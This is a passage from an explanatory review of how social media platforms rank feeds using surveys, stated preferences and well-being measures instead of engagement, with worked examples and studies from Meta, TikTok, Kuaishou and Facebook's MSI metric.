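| Shows the videos | Control, liberty | Mental and physical health |
| Quietly hides them from users it thinks have the disorder | Mental and physical health | Control, privacy, transparency |
| Hides them from those users and explains why | Mental and physical health, transparency | Control, privacy |
| Shows fewer dieting videos to everyone | Mental and physical health, privacy | Usefulness, creators' freedom of expression |

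A classifier's mistakes make the choice harder. Suppose 100,000 users ask for dieting videos and 5,000 of them have an eating disorder (the figures are invented). A classifier that detects 80% of the people with a disorder and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 4,000 people who have one and 4,750 who don't, and miss 1,000 who do. Most of those who lose the videos will be healthy, and some may be following a doctor's advice. A better classifier would make fewer mistakes, but the company would still have to decide how many healthy people it may frustrate to protect one who is ill, and nothing in the table helps with that decision.

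The other lists don't settle the matter either. Schwartz's circle places independent action and personal security in opposite groups, so the theory predicts a conflict but doesn't resolve it. Kerlin comes closest to a rule, writing that safety and wellbeing take priority when something threatens them, until the person has restored them. But this describes how people usually behave, and the user who asks for dieting videos does not seem to be behaving that way.

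Alexandria lets users set the weights, so it would follow the request. This puts control above health, which is one of the disputed answers, so the approach only looks neutral. Kolluri and colleagues leave conflicts between values to future work.

Stray and colleagues believe that only public debate can provide answers, and they mention juries of users as one possible method. Such procedures would have to include people with eating disorders, their families and the people who make the videos.

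### Did the table become a shared vocabulary?

The authors can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that they never claimed the list was complete or universal, and doubted that a complete one was possible. They wanted a "shared language" and a starting point for people from different fields, who had been discussing the same problems under headings such as fairness, integrity, well-being and human rights.

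That is a fair answer to the complaints that values are missing and that the table sets no priorities, since a vocabulary doesn't need priorities. It is a weaker defense of the indicators, because people who use the same word but measure different things by it will still misunderstand each other.

Later researchers have used the table, though mostly as one source among several. Kolluri and colleagues started with all 31 values, then dropped nearly half and redefined some of the rest. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues preferred Schwartz, and objected that Alexandria does not record which values conflict. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on reranking and places Alexandria within an agenda set out by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who argued for building societal values into social media algorithms. At the BBC, Kerlin later helped define measures of public service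 value for its digital products, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Lianne Kerlin*.

These researchers broadly agree that a feed should serve values beyond those that engagement captures, but they have not agreed on how to define them. For example, two teams could both report increasing "diversity" when one had added news sources and the other had promoted posts about respecting other cultures.

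## Can survey answers replace clicks as the ranking signal?

A company that can't decide which values to promote could ask people what they thought of individual items, such as posts or videos. Researchers call this an item-level survey. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, Instagram whether a video was entertaining or funny, and YouTube what they thought of a video.

Survey answers avoid two of the problems with clicks. People answer after seeing the item, so a misleading headline is less likely to fool them. The company also chooses whom to ask. A small share of users often produces most of the likes and comments, and organized groups can deliberately add more, but neither group has much influence over who ends up in a random sample.

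### Turning answers into a score

Nobody would put up with a question after every post. Companies therefore ask about a tiny share of posts and predict the remaining answers, in four steps:

1. Show the question to a random sample of users, about an item they have just seen.
2. Give extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply.
3. Train a model to predict the answer from what the company knows about the user and the item.
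4. Run the model on every candidate item, multiply the prediction by a weight, and add it to the scoring formula.

In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Stray told Hendrix (2024) that predicting a survey answer takes the same technology as predicting a click. In 2019, YouTube described a system that uses a neural network to predict survey answers.

Suppose the company in the three-post example starts asking users whether posts were worth their time. Its model predicts that the chance of a yes is 0.2 for the angry political post, 0.8 for the how-to guide and 0.6 for the friend's photo. The company gives the answer a weight of 1.2.

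| Post | Old score | Predicted "worth your time" | Added to the score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an angry political post | 0.80 | 0.2 | 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 | 1.04 |
| B: a how-to guide | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 1.26 |
| C: a friend's photo | 0.50 | 0.6 | 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 | 1.22 |

The order is now B, C, A. One extra term has moved the how-to guide from last place to first.

The result depends heavily on the weight, though. At a weight of 0.5, the scores would be 0.90, 0.70 and 0.80, the same order as before the survey. The political post loses first place only above a weight of 0.75, and the guide takes first place only above 1. A company using any of these weights could truthfully say that it uses surveys in ranking.

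### Correcting for people who don't answer

Some people like answering surveys and most ignore them. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe how TikTok deals with this. They train a second model to predict how likely each user is to submit an answer, based partly on how many surveys the user has answered before. They then weight each answer by one divided by that probability, a method called inverse propensity weighting.

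Suppose TikTok asks 1,000 people whether they liked a video, and 200 of them are keen on surveys. Half of those 200 answer, but only 5% of the other 800 do.

| Group | People asked | Answers | Answers of "I like it" | Weight per answer | Weighted answers | Weighted "I like it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen on surveys | 200 | 100 | 80 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 200 | 160 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 40 | 16 | 1 / 0.05 = 20 | 800 | 320 |

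The raw answers suggest that 96 of 140 people, or 69%, liked the video. After weighting, the figure is 480 out of 1,000, or 48%.

The correction works only for differences the company can observe. If people who regret watching a video tend to close the app before the question appears, and otherwise look just like those who stay, no weighting will recover their answers. Google worked on the same problem in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, which concerns a large commercial system that ranks items using both predicted satisfaction and predicted engagement.

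TikTok uses its surveys largely to find videos that it should show less. One survey asks whether the user liked a video, and the model predicts whether the user would answer "I don't like it". Another asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, whether it is sexually suggestive, hateful, violent, spammy or otherwise objectionable. The company multiplies each predicted answer by a weight and adds the result to the scores for likes, follows and so on. According to Yu and colleagues, the launched model reduced reports by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

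### What platforms had learned by 2024

The best record of industry practice at that time is the workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used models that predict answers to item-level surveys. One of them reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though its models sometimes did better. (A correlation of 0 would mean that the predictions were useless, and 1 that they tracked the answers perfectly.)

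A correlation of 0.2 is low enough to change the three-post example. A well-calibrated model with such weak predictive power has to keep its predictions close to the average. If half of all answers are yes, most of its predictions will fall between about 0.4 and 0.6. If it predicts 0.40 for the political post, 0.60 for the guide and 0.53 for the photo, the scores at the same weight of 1.2 are 1.28, 1.02 and 1.14, and the political post ranks first again. The company would need a weight above 2.5 to rank the guide above the political post.

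Survey answers are hard to predict, partly because they are noisy. Someone might rate the same video differently on another day, so no model could predict every answer. But even a weak prediction can make a difference over millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Several platforms noted that a survey model's accuracy varied by subject, for instance between cats and politics, so they might need to collect extra answers on subjects where it did badly. Several also said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this, though Meta has since published some.

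### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026 Meta described a survey model for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the user how well the video they just watched matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, converts them to yes or no, and trains a small model to predict them. This model uses the main ranking model's existing predictions and new features describing the user's behavior and the video.

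Meta compared the survey model with the rules of thumb that it had previously used to guess people's interests.

| Measure | Rules of thumb | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all guesses that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of videos picked as matches that users said were matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of the videos users called matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

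This is a clear improvement over a poor starting point, but users say that more than a third of the videos the new model picks as matches are still not matches.

Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reported a gain in retention but gave no figure. The company now uses the predicted survey answer early in the process to find better candidates, and in the final scoring formula to give promising videos a "modest boost".

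The rise in high ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta trained the model to predict answers to nearly the same question. The rise in engagement is more surprising, since the survey was meant to correct for engagement. One explanation is that the question asks about interest. Someone who argues about politics every evening would say an angry political post matches their interests very well, whether or not they are glad to have seen it.

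### Asking people whether they will come back

Other researchers at Meta looked for a question that would predict retention. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared this question with two others in surveys across 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The surveys appeared at random after videos, including ones the user had skipped.

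The researchers tried to predict whether each person would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. They began with a model that used only behavior, content and demographics, then added the answer to one survey question at a time.

| Information added to the model | Number of answers | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 76,263 | 78.0% |
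| How well it matched the user's interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| How likely the user was to return for more like it | 63,708 | 83.0% |

The "worth your time" question added nothing, and the question about interest added nothing significant. Bakhshi and colleagues found that the question about returning also helped with people who had little history on the platform, raising accuracy from 73% to 76%. For those people, an answer of "very likely" was a stronger positive sign than any like, share or comment.

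To use the question in ranking, they trained a model to predict whether a user would give a positive answer. They left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model worse. Most predictions do not change a video's score at all. With p as the predicted probability of a positive answer, the rule is:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
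- otherwise, leave the score alone

Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos receiving a bonus would deserve it, and the lower threshold so that 60% of the demoted videos would deserve demotion. They do not give the values of α and β.

In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and the like rate rose by 0.169%. Negative signals changed more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. The live effect on retention may be so small partly because the ranking uses predicted survey answers, while the 83% figure comes from real ones.

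*Retentive Relevance* presents these results as a sign that users and the company want the same thing. The evidence doesn't show this, because people can expect to return for more of something without valuing it, as many smokers do with cigarettes. Bakhshi and colleagues do acknowledge that their results cover only next-day return and a two-week test, and don't establish any longer-run benefit to users.

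### A questionnaire for one view in 200

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks users more directly about satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that its app shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen, with the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and people respond less than 2% of the time, so Kuaishou gets fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views.

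If engineers mixed questionnaire answers into the training data, the behavioral data would overwhelm them. Li and colleagues therefore built a system called EASQ with two branches. The main branch learns from behavior and the other from the questionnaire. A small set of extra parameters lets the main branch use what the questionnaire branch has learned, but neither branch's errors change the other's parameters.

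The training process minimizes a sum of three errors:

total error = behavior error + λ₁ × questionnaire error + λ₂ × alignment error

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ control how much the questionnaire counts. The third term pushes the main branch toward the questionnaire answers. It comes from direct preference optimization, a technique for training language models on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Here the pair consists of a more satisfying video, x⁺, and a less satisfying one, x⁻:

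alignment error = −log σ(β × [log(main(x⁺) / ref(x⁺)) − log(main(x⁻) / ref(x⁻))])

In this formula, main(x) is the main branch's score for video x, ref(x) is the questionnaire branch's score, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The error shrinks as the gap between the two videos' scores in the main branch grows relative to the gap in the questionnaire branch. Language model developers normally use a frozen copy of an earlier model as the reference. Li and colleagues use the live questionnaire branch because a frozen copy would soon be out of date as tastes change.

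They tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of the app, with 5.1% of the main traffic.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

The gains are small but consistent, and the survey's design and validation make them harder to interpret. Kuaishou shows the question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so it gets no answers from people who swipe away at once. Li and colleagues defend the questionnaire by noting that satisfied people watched and liked the video more than they usually do. But if behavior is too noisy to measure satisfaction, its agreement with the survey is weak evidence that the survey measures satisfaction.

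Later work has treated EASQ as a serious competitor. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tested its method on top of both EASQ and EMER, the behavior-trained ranker that EASQ developed from. It describes only EMER as fully deployed. *DrEM* (2026) ran a similar pair of tests and argued that its method had less to correct in EASQ because the questionnaire had already removed some of the noise.

### What if a feed followed people's answers exactly?

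These company tests changed the ranking slightly and mostly measured what the companies cared about. Smitha Milli, whose earlier method for Twitter inferred value from behavior, later tried asking people directly. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed without showing them the feed, while the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They could take part up to four times, and they completed 1,730 surveys, according to the 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues.

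For each tweet, people said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets, answering yes, indifferent or no. They also described the emotions in the tweet and their own reaction. If the tweet was political, they said how it made them feel about people on the left and the right.

The table compares the ranked feed with the chronological one. It shows differences in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of each measure, so that readers can compare the rows. As a rough guide, many social scientists call 0.2 SD a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.

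| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
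| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Overall, people liked the engagement-ranked feed slightly more than a chronological one, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. The ranked feed heightened all their emotions, including anger, sadness and anxiety, although the researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about 20 per person. They scored each answer 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, kept the ten tweets with the highest scores, and broke ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed.

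But nearly all of this feed's reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People's feelings about the two sides also didn't differ significantly from their feelings after reading the engagement tweets. In the three-post example, a user who agrees with the angry political post might well say they want more like it, and a feed that follows their answers would keep it near the top.

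Part of this may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. People may favor their own group deliberately in politics but by reflex in some other areas.

Milli and colleagues also found a partial remedy. If someone wants seven of the 20 tweets, is indifferent to six and rejects the rest, a ten-tweet feed has room for three of the six. Those places can be filled with the least hostile tweets instead of a random choice. This variant greatly reduced hostile content without adding more from the reader's own side, but it relies on a judgment about hostility that users did not make themselves.

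The comparison with stated preferences was exploratory and limited to 20 tweets, about half of which engagement ranking had selected. A platform could choose from many more tweets and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. But Milli and colleagues used people's real answers, while a platform would have to predict them, so its feed would follow users' wishes less closely. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, against 33%) and more often Democrats.

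A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), looked at values instead of individual preferences. The researchers labeled the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 people in the United States. They attribute the mismatch between the feeds and users' stated values to tensions within engagement.

### Who chooses the question?

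The way a company words its survey question can determine what gets promoted. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people often answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make others angry. Participants also said they rarely got anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales, because "worth your time" is such an easy standard to meet. In one survey, YouTube addressed this by offering only one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones ranging from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

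Companies also choose survey questions for the results they produce. Several platforms experimented with wording until the answers matched quality metrics they already used. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can search for a harmless-sounding question that justifies a controversial demotion. It could then say that users asked for the change.

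*Retentive Relevance* took a similar approach but designed its question to predict retention. A company that chose questions by how well they predict retention would drop "worth your time", which failed to predict whether people came back the next day, even though it is closer to asking whether they valued what they saw. The person who argues about politics every evening might say that post A was barely worth their time, matched their interests a great deal, and was very likely to bring them back. An honest answer would push the post down or up depending on which question the company asked.

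### Added to behavior

Surveys have not replaced behavior as the ranking signal at any of these companies. TikTok adds predicted survey answers to its other scores, and Facebook uses them to raise or lower scores slightly. Kuaishou ranks videos by the output of its model's main branch, which still learns mostly from behavior. It uses the questionnaire only to influence that branch's training.

Even the predicted survey answers depend on behavior. Meta's interest model takes the main system's predictions as inputs, so its output is still partly based on the same clicks and watch time, adjusted to fit the survey answers. This is hard to avoid when so few people answer. A company can learn from a small sample that a like means less for one kind of video than for another, but it can't learn each user's tastes from one answer per 10,000 views.

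Few researchers want to abandon behavioral data. Milli and colleagues argue for giving stated preferences more weight, but expect them to "complement rather than replace" engagement. Ravi Iyer, a co-author of the workshop paper who spent over four years at Meta, told Hendrix in 2024 that engagement terms had always dominated ranking and still did. The later company papers describe better survey models, but the companies still use these models to correct a ranking based largely on behavior.

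## Can a feed be ranked for its users' long-term well-being?

Someone can enjoy every video they watch in an evening and still be worse off because they went to bed at two and didn't call anyone back. An item-level survey, which covers one video at a time, will miss this because the harm comes from the total. To find out whether people are better off, a company needs user-level surveys, which cover their lives or their overall time on the platform.

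### Questions about a whole life

Psychologists, doctors and governments already have many such questions.

| Instrument | What it measures | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction scales | How people judge their lives overall | "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" (0 to 10) |
| Affect scales | Recent feelings | "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" (0 to 10) |
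| GAD-7 and PHQ-8 | Symptoms of anxiety and depression over the past two weeks | How often the person has felt "nervous, anxious or on edge" |
| Neely Social Media Index | Good and bad experiences on a particular platform | Whether the person has "experienced a meaningful connection with others" there |

The wording for life satisfaction and happiness comes from Britain's Office for National Statistics. The two can diverge, so a company would have to decide which it wanted to raise. New parents, for example, may be exhausted and irritable but very satisfied with their lives.

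The IEEE's collection of well-being metrics, one of the sources for the 2022 table of values, is part of the IEEE 7010 standard. According to the Partnership on AI, the standard also recommends testing a product by measuring users' well-being before and after a change and comparing the difference with that of people who don't use the product. Suppose users' life satisfaction falls from 7.2 to 7.1 during a bleak winter, while non-users' falls from 7.3 to 7.0. The product's estimated effect is then a gain of 0.2. That estimate is right only if the winter would have affected both groups equally, which is doubtful when people choose whether to join. Randomly assigning users to the old or new version avoids this problem.

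The Neely Center at the University of Southern California surveys a nationally representative sample of US adults (1,965 in the first results) for its *Social Media Index* (2023). It asks whether, on each platform, they have learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, been affected negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. YouTube had the largest share who had learned something useful, at 47.9%, but only 8.7% reported a meaningful connection there. Twitter had the largest share who had seen something they considered bad for the world, at 31.3%, compared with 2% for LinkedIn.

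The index can't separate the effect of ranking from everything else about a service. Text messaging, which has no recommender, scored highest for meaningful connection, at 47.5%.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-known attempt to rank a feed in the name of well-being began in January 2018. Research had suggested that social media was worse for people who scrolled passively than for those who interacted with others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Responding to criticism, Facebook makes news feed changes to spur more interaction* (2018). Facebook therefore decided to favor posts it predicted users might want to discuss with friends and to show less from publishers and businesses, as Mosseri (2018), head of the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Mark Zuckerberg expected some measures of engagement to fall, according to HotHardware's *Facebook Rethinks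 News Feed To Prioritize Interactions With Friends And Family*.

Documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 suggest another motive. Metz reported for CNN, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, that users had been liking, commenting and resharing less in late 2017, and that Facebook built the first version of its new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month. Facebook gave each interaction a number of points.

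| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words, so "You people make me sick" would qualify but "Congratulations!" would not. The insult would earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points if it came from a stranger, equal to 18 likes from members of the same group.

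In researching the weights, Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and learned that they cared more about who was interacting with them than how. But it also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write in response, so the weights partly reflected what keeps people posting. Jenna Burrell of the research organization Data & Society told Metz that the document didn't mention asking users about the content of the posts and comments.

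### What the points rewarded

The change worked for the company at first. During 2018 it increased likes and comments, daily users, revenue, and even the time people spent looking at the feed. In India, however, it reduced the number of daily Android users, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that it no longer brought people back more often.

Some employees were worried by then. A memo from November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. In April 2019 another note recorded complaints from European political parties that they now had to post far more negative content to be seen. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative.

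This evidence is limited because the memo reported only a correlation, and campaign staff may prefer to blame Facebook for their own attacks. Still, the parties described a change in what they wrote, which a test comparing two groups of users would not detect.

Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking had given every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it told employees that the weight would fall to zero. According to a planning document from that July, the team had asked its communications staff whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

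Facebook's spokeswoman replied to CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said the company had based MSI on a lot of research, tested three versions before the launch, and kept updating the formula.

Facebook evaluated whether the change improved well-being, though it had published no results when Stray criticized the company in 2020. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people in 2018, which compared users with a group that had spent six months without the change. The survey found no difference in general well-being, but the share of people who were highly satisfied with Facebook rose by 0.5%.

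MSI used interaction as a proxy for well-being, and the number of comments as a proxy for interaction. Both choices were reasonable given how people behaved in 2017. But once the number of comments determined what people saw, publishers and political parties had a reason to provoke comments, and a comment became a less reliable sign that two people had enjoyed each other's company. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to change meaning once people use it as a target.

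### Why well-being surveys rarely guide ranking

Companies ask users how they feel about a product in general but often don't use the answers to optimize the feed, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. One obstacle is that teams decide whether to launch a change before a questionnaire about the past two weeks could detect much of its effect.

Survey answers are also scarce. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender run for research, which sends its readers weekly surveys. Its developers cut the surveys to one question for each thing they wanted to measure, but very few readers answered. The developers are considering paying people.

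The greatest difficulty is that the answers hardly move. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift well-being, polarization and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. The largest field test of alternative rankings found no effect on well-being either. The number of people needed to detect a difference of d standard deviations in a simple comparison of two equal groups is:

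people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a difference of 0.03 SD, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group. The last column below is based on an assumed response rate of 2%.

| Difference to detect | Answers needed per group | People to ask per group |
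|---|---|---|
| 0.15 SD | 700 | 35,000 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 314,000 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 871,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 7.8 million |

The company can survey fewer people if it asks the same ones before and after the change. If their two answers have a correlation of 0.7, it needs only about half as many. A company as large as Facebook can run a survey that size for an occasional big decision, but not for every small change, and most companies can't run one at all.

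An effect this small can still matter. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on the 0-to-10 scale, 0.03 SD is 0.06 points, the same average change as six people in every hundred moving up by a whole point. On a platform with a billion users, that would be 60 million people. The average can also hide a larger effect on some users. A 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest.

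By this standard, Facebook's survey of 100,000 people was good. With two groups of equal size, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 SD. It is fairly strong evidence that MSI did little for the average user's well-being in six months, though it can't rule out effects that reached both groups.

Even a clear result would be hard to use in a ranking model. Someone who sees 200 posts a day sees 6,000 between monthly surveys, and engineers can't tell from one answer which posts helped.

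Companies have had more success with narrower questions, and one platform at the workshop advised that "a narrow scope works". Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced things like bullying or misinformation in the past seven days, and Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes often affect answers to such questions. When Instagram tried hiding like counts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavorably with others, but general well-being stayed the same.

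### Ranking for an outcome that comes late

One remedy is to find a short-term measure that predicts the long-term one. Suppose a company has run 50 ranking experiments for six months each. For each experiment, it compares the changes in several measures after two weeks with the change in life satisfaction at the end. If one early measure reliably predicts the later result, teams can use it for everyday decisions. A platform at the workshop suggested surveys about a user's last session as an intermediate measure. But each of the 50 experiments would need thousands of survey answers, and a proxy that worked for past kinds of ranking changes may fail for a new kind.

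A good proxy also has to be predictable. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) considers how faithfully each user action reflects what users value and how noisy predictions of that action are. On a large dataset of links shared on Facebook, weights that balanced the two gave users more value than either Facebook's own weights or weights chosen for faithfulness alone. They also reduced misinformation, although they were not chosen to do so. The result depends on how the paper defined value in that dataset, which contains no later measurements of anyone's well-being.

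Reinforcement learning takes on the delay more directly. In this method, a system tries different actions and learns which sequences bring the most reward over time. It maximizes a sum such as:

total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards on successive days, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later days. For example, the reward could be a user's daily answer, out of 10, to a question about how they feel. If a feed of angry political posts gets 8, 5 and 5 over three days and a calmer feed gets 6, 7 and 7, the totals with γ at 0.9 are 16.55 and 17.97. The system would choose the calmer feed even though it scored lower on the first day.

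The 2020 workshop at the Partnership on AI proposed roughly this, with a panel of users whom the company would pay to answer surveys. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) takes up the idea of a feed that adapts to emotions, but leaves consent and safeguards to future deployments. A system trained on survey answers could learn to improve the answers without improving anyone's life. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for experimenters, warns that the posts shown just before a survey can influence the response, so a system rewarded for good answers could learn to show pleasant posts at that moment.

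Others would ask people to look back on their use. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats the settings users choose as the best evidence of what they want over the long run, followed by the accounts they follow and by surveys. It recommends that outsiders check the results by asking people whether they regret their time on the platform or feel they have lost control of it. Regret and loss of control are easier to measure than life satisfaction because people can answer about the platform specifically. But avoiding them is a different goal from improving well-being, since people can have good reasons to endorse a habit that makes them anxious, such as following a war closely.

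### Removing toxic posts

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering out insults makes people feel better. They used a browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit that hid posts and comments if a classifier predicted that at least a third of people would call them toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a conversation.

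The researchers assigned 60% of participants to toxicity filtering. For half of them, the extension also hid posts that treated other groups as inferior or less human. Another 20% saw everything, and for the last 20% the extension hid a similar amount of content at random. The experiment ran once during the 2024 US election campaign and again in 2025. Participants answered the GAD-7 and PHQ-8 questionnaires at the start, after six weeks and after twelve weeks.

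After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression among people with the filter had risen by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the others. That is 0.7 points on the 21-point anxiety scale and about one point on a 27-point depression scale. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so the disruption of the feed doesn't explain the increase.

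Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from those around them. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. The effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and almost absent among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. When the researchers could identify the side behind a toxic political post that the filter removed, it was usually the user's own. People also rated themselves less favorably compared with others, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

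The direction of the Warwick result is more believable than its size. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, and the effect was similar in both rounds and still there at twelve weeks. But only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled were in the main analysis, because the rest did not complete the second survey or had no recorded activity. Dropping out was unrelated to the filter, which reduces the risk of bias. Even with before-and-after measurements, a sample this small could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 SD or more, and studies of that size tend to overestimate the effects they find. Earlier experiments that paid people to leave Facebook altogether for several weeks found improvements of only 0.06 to 0.09 SD.

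Quitting Facebook and filtering it can have opposite effects, since quitting also removes things like envy of other people's holidays. The experiment measured only the people reading the posts, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues stress that toxic content does serious harm to others. They suggest labeling it and letting users decide whether to look, or filtering friends more lightly than celebrities and institutions. The result is still awkward for a company that wants to raise well-being, because a lower toxicity score looks like progress but went with more anxiety in this experiment.

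### The experiment planned with Meta

None of this tested a feed that learns from its users' answers over months. In a 2023 WIRED article, *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, Stray and Hadfield announced a study that would. Meta employees had spent two years planning it with researchers from Toronto, Berkeley, MIT and other universities.

The researchers planned to pay volunteers to answer repeated surveys over three months about good experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends or getting useful advice. The questions were adapted from the Online Social Support Scale. The researchers would then model how the sources and topics in each person's feed related to their later answers, and repeat the experiment with a feed that favored whatever the model predicted would improve those answers. They hoped to show that a company could steer a feed by any survey it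 chose, not to have Meta adopt these particular questions.

Some organizations refused to join because they saw work with Meta as a public relations exercise, or feared that others would. The academics negotiated unusual terms. Meta could block or alter the publication only over legitimate privacy and confidentiality concerns, the results and any inventions would be in the public domain, and if the project stopped, the researchers could publicly explain why.

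According to the article, the study would start later in 2023, but either side could still derail it. As of December 2026, neither Meta nor the academics appear to have published any results or announced that they had cancelled it. Stray later helped build the browser extension that the Warwick team used, which changes what people see on Facebook without Meta's cooperation.

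## How can affected communities and creators shape the objective?

A company that ranks by survey answers still writes the questions, and it usually asks only users. This leaves out other people the ranking affects, such as musicians whose songs have dropped out of playlists.

In 2021, Stray and colleagues proposed participation that would include affected communities and creators. They expected the hard parts to be identifying the stakeholders, deciding how to involve them, and settling their competing demands. The available methods differ mainly in how much participants can decide.

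| Method | What participants do | What the organization still decides |
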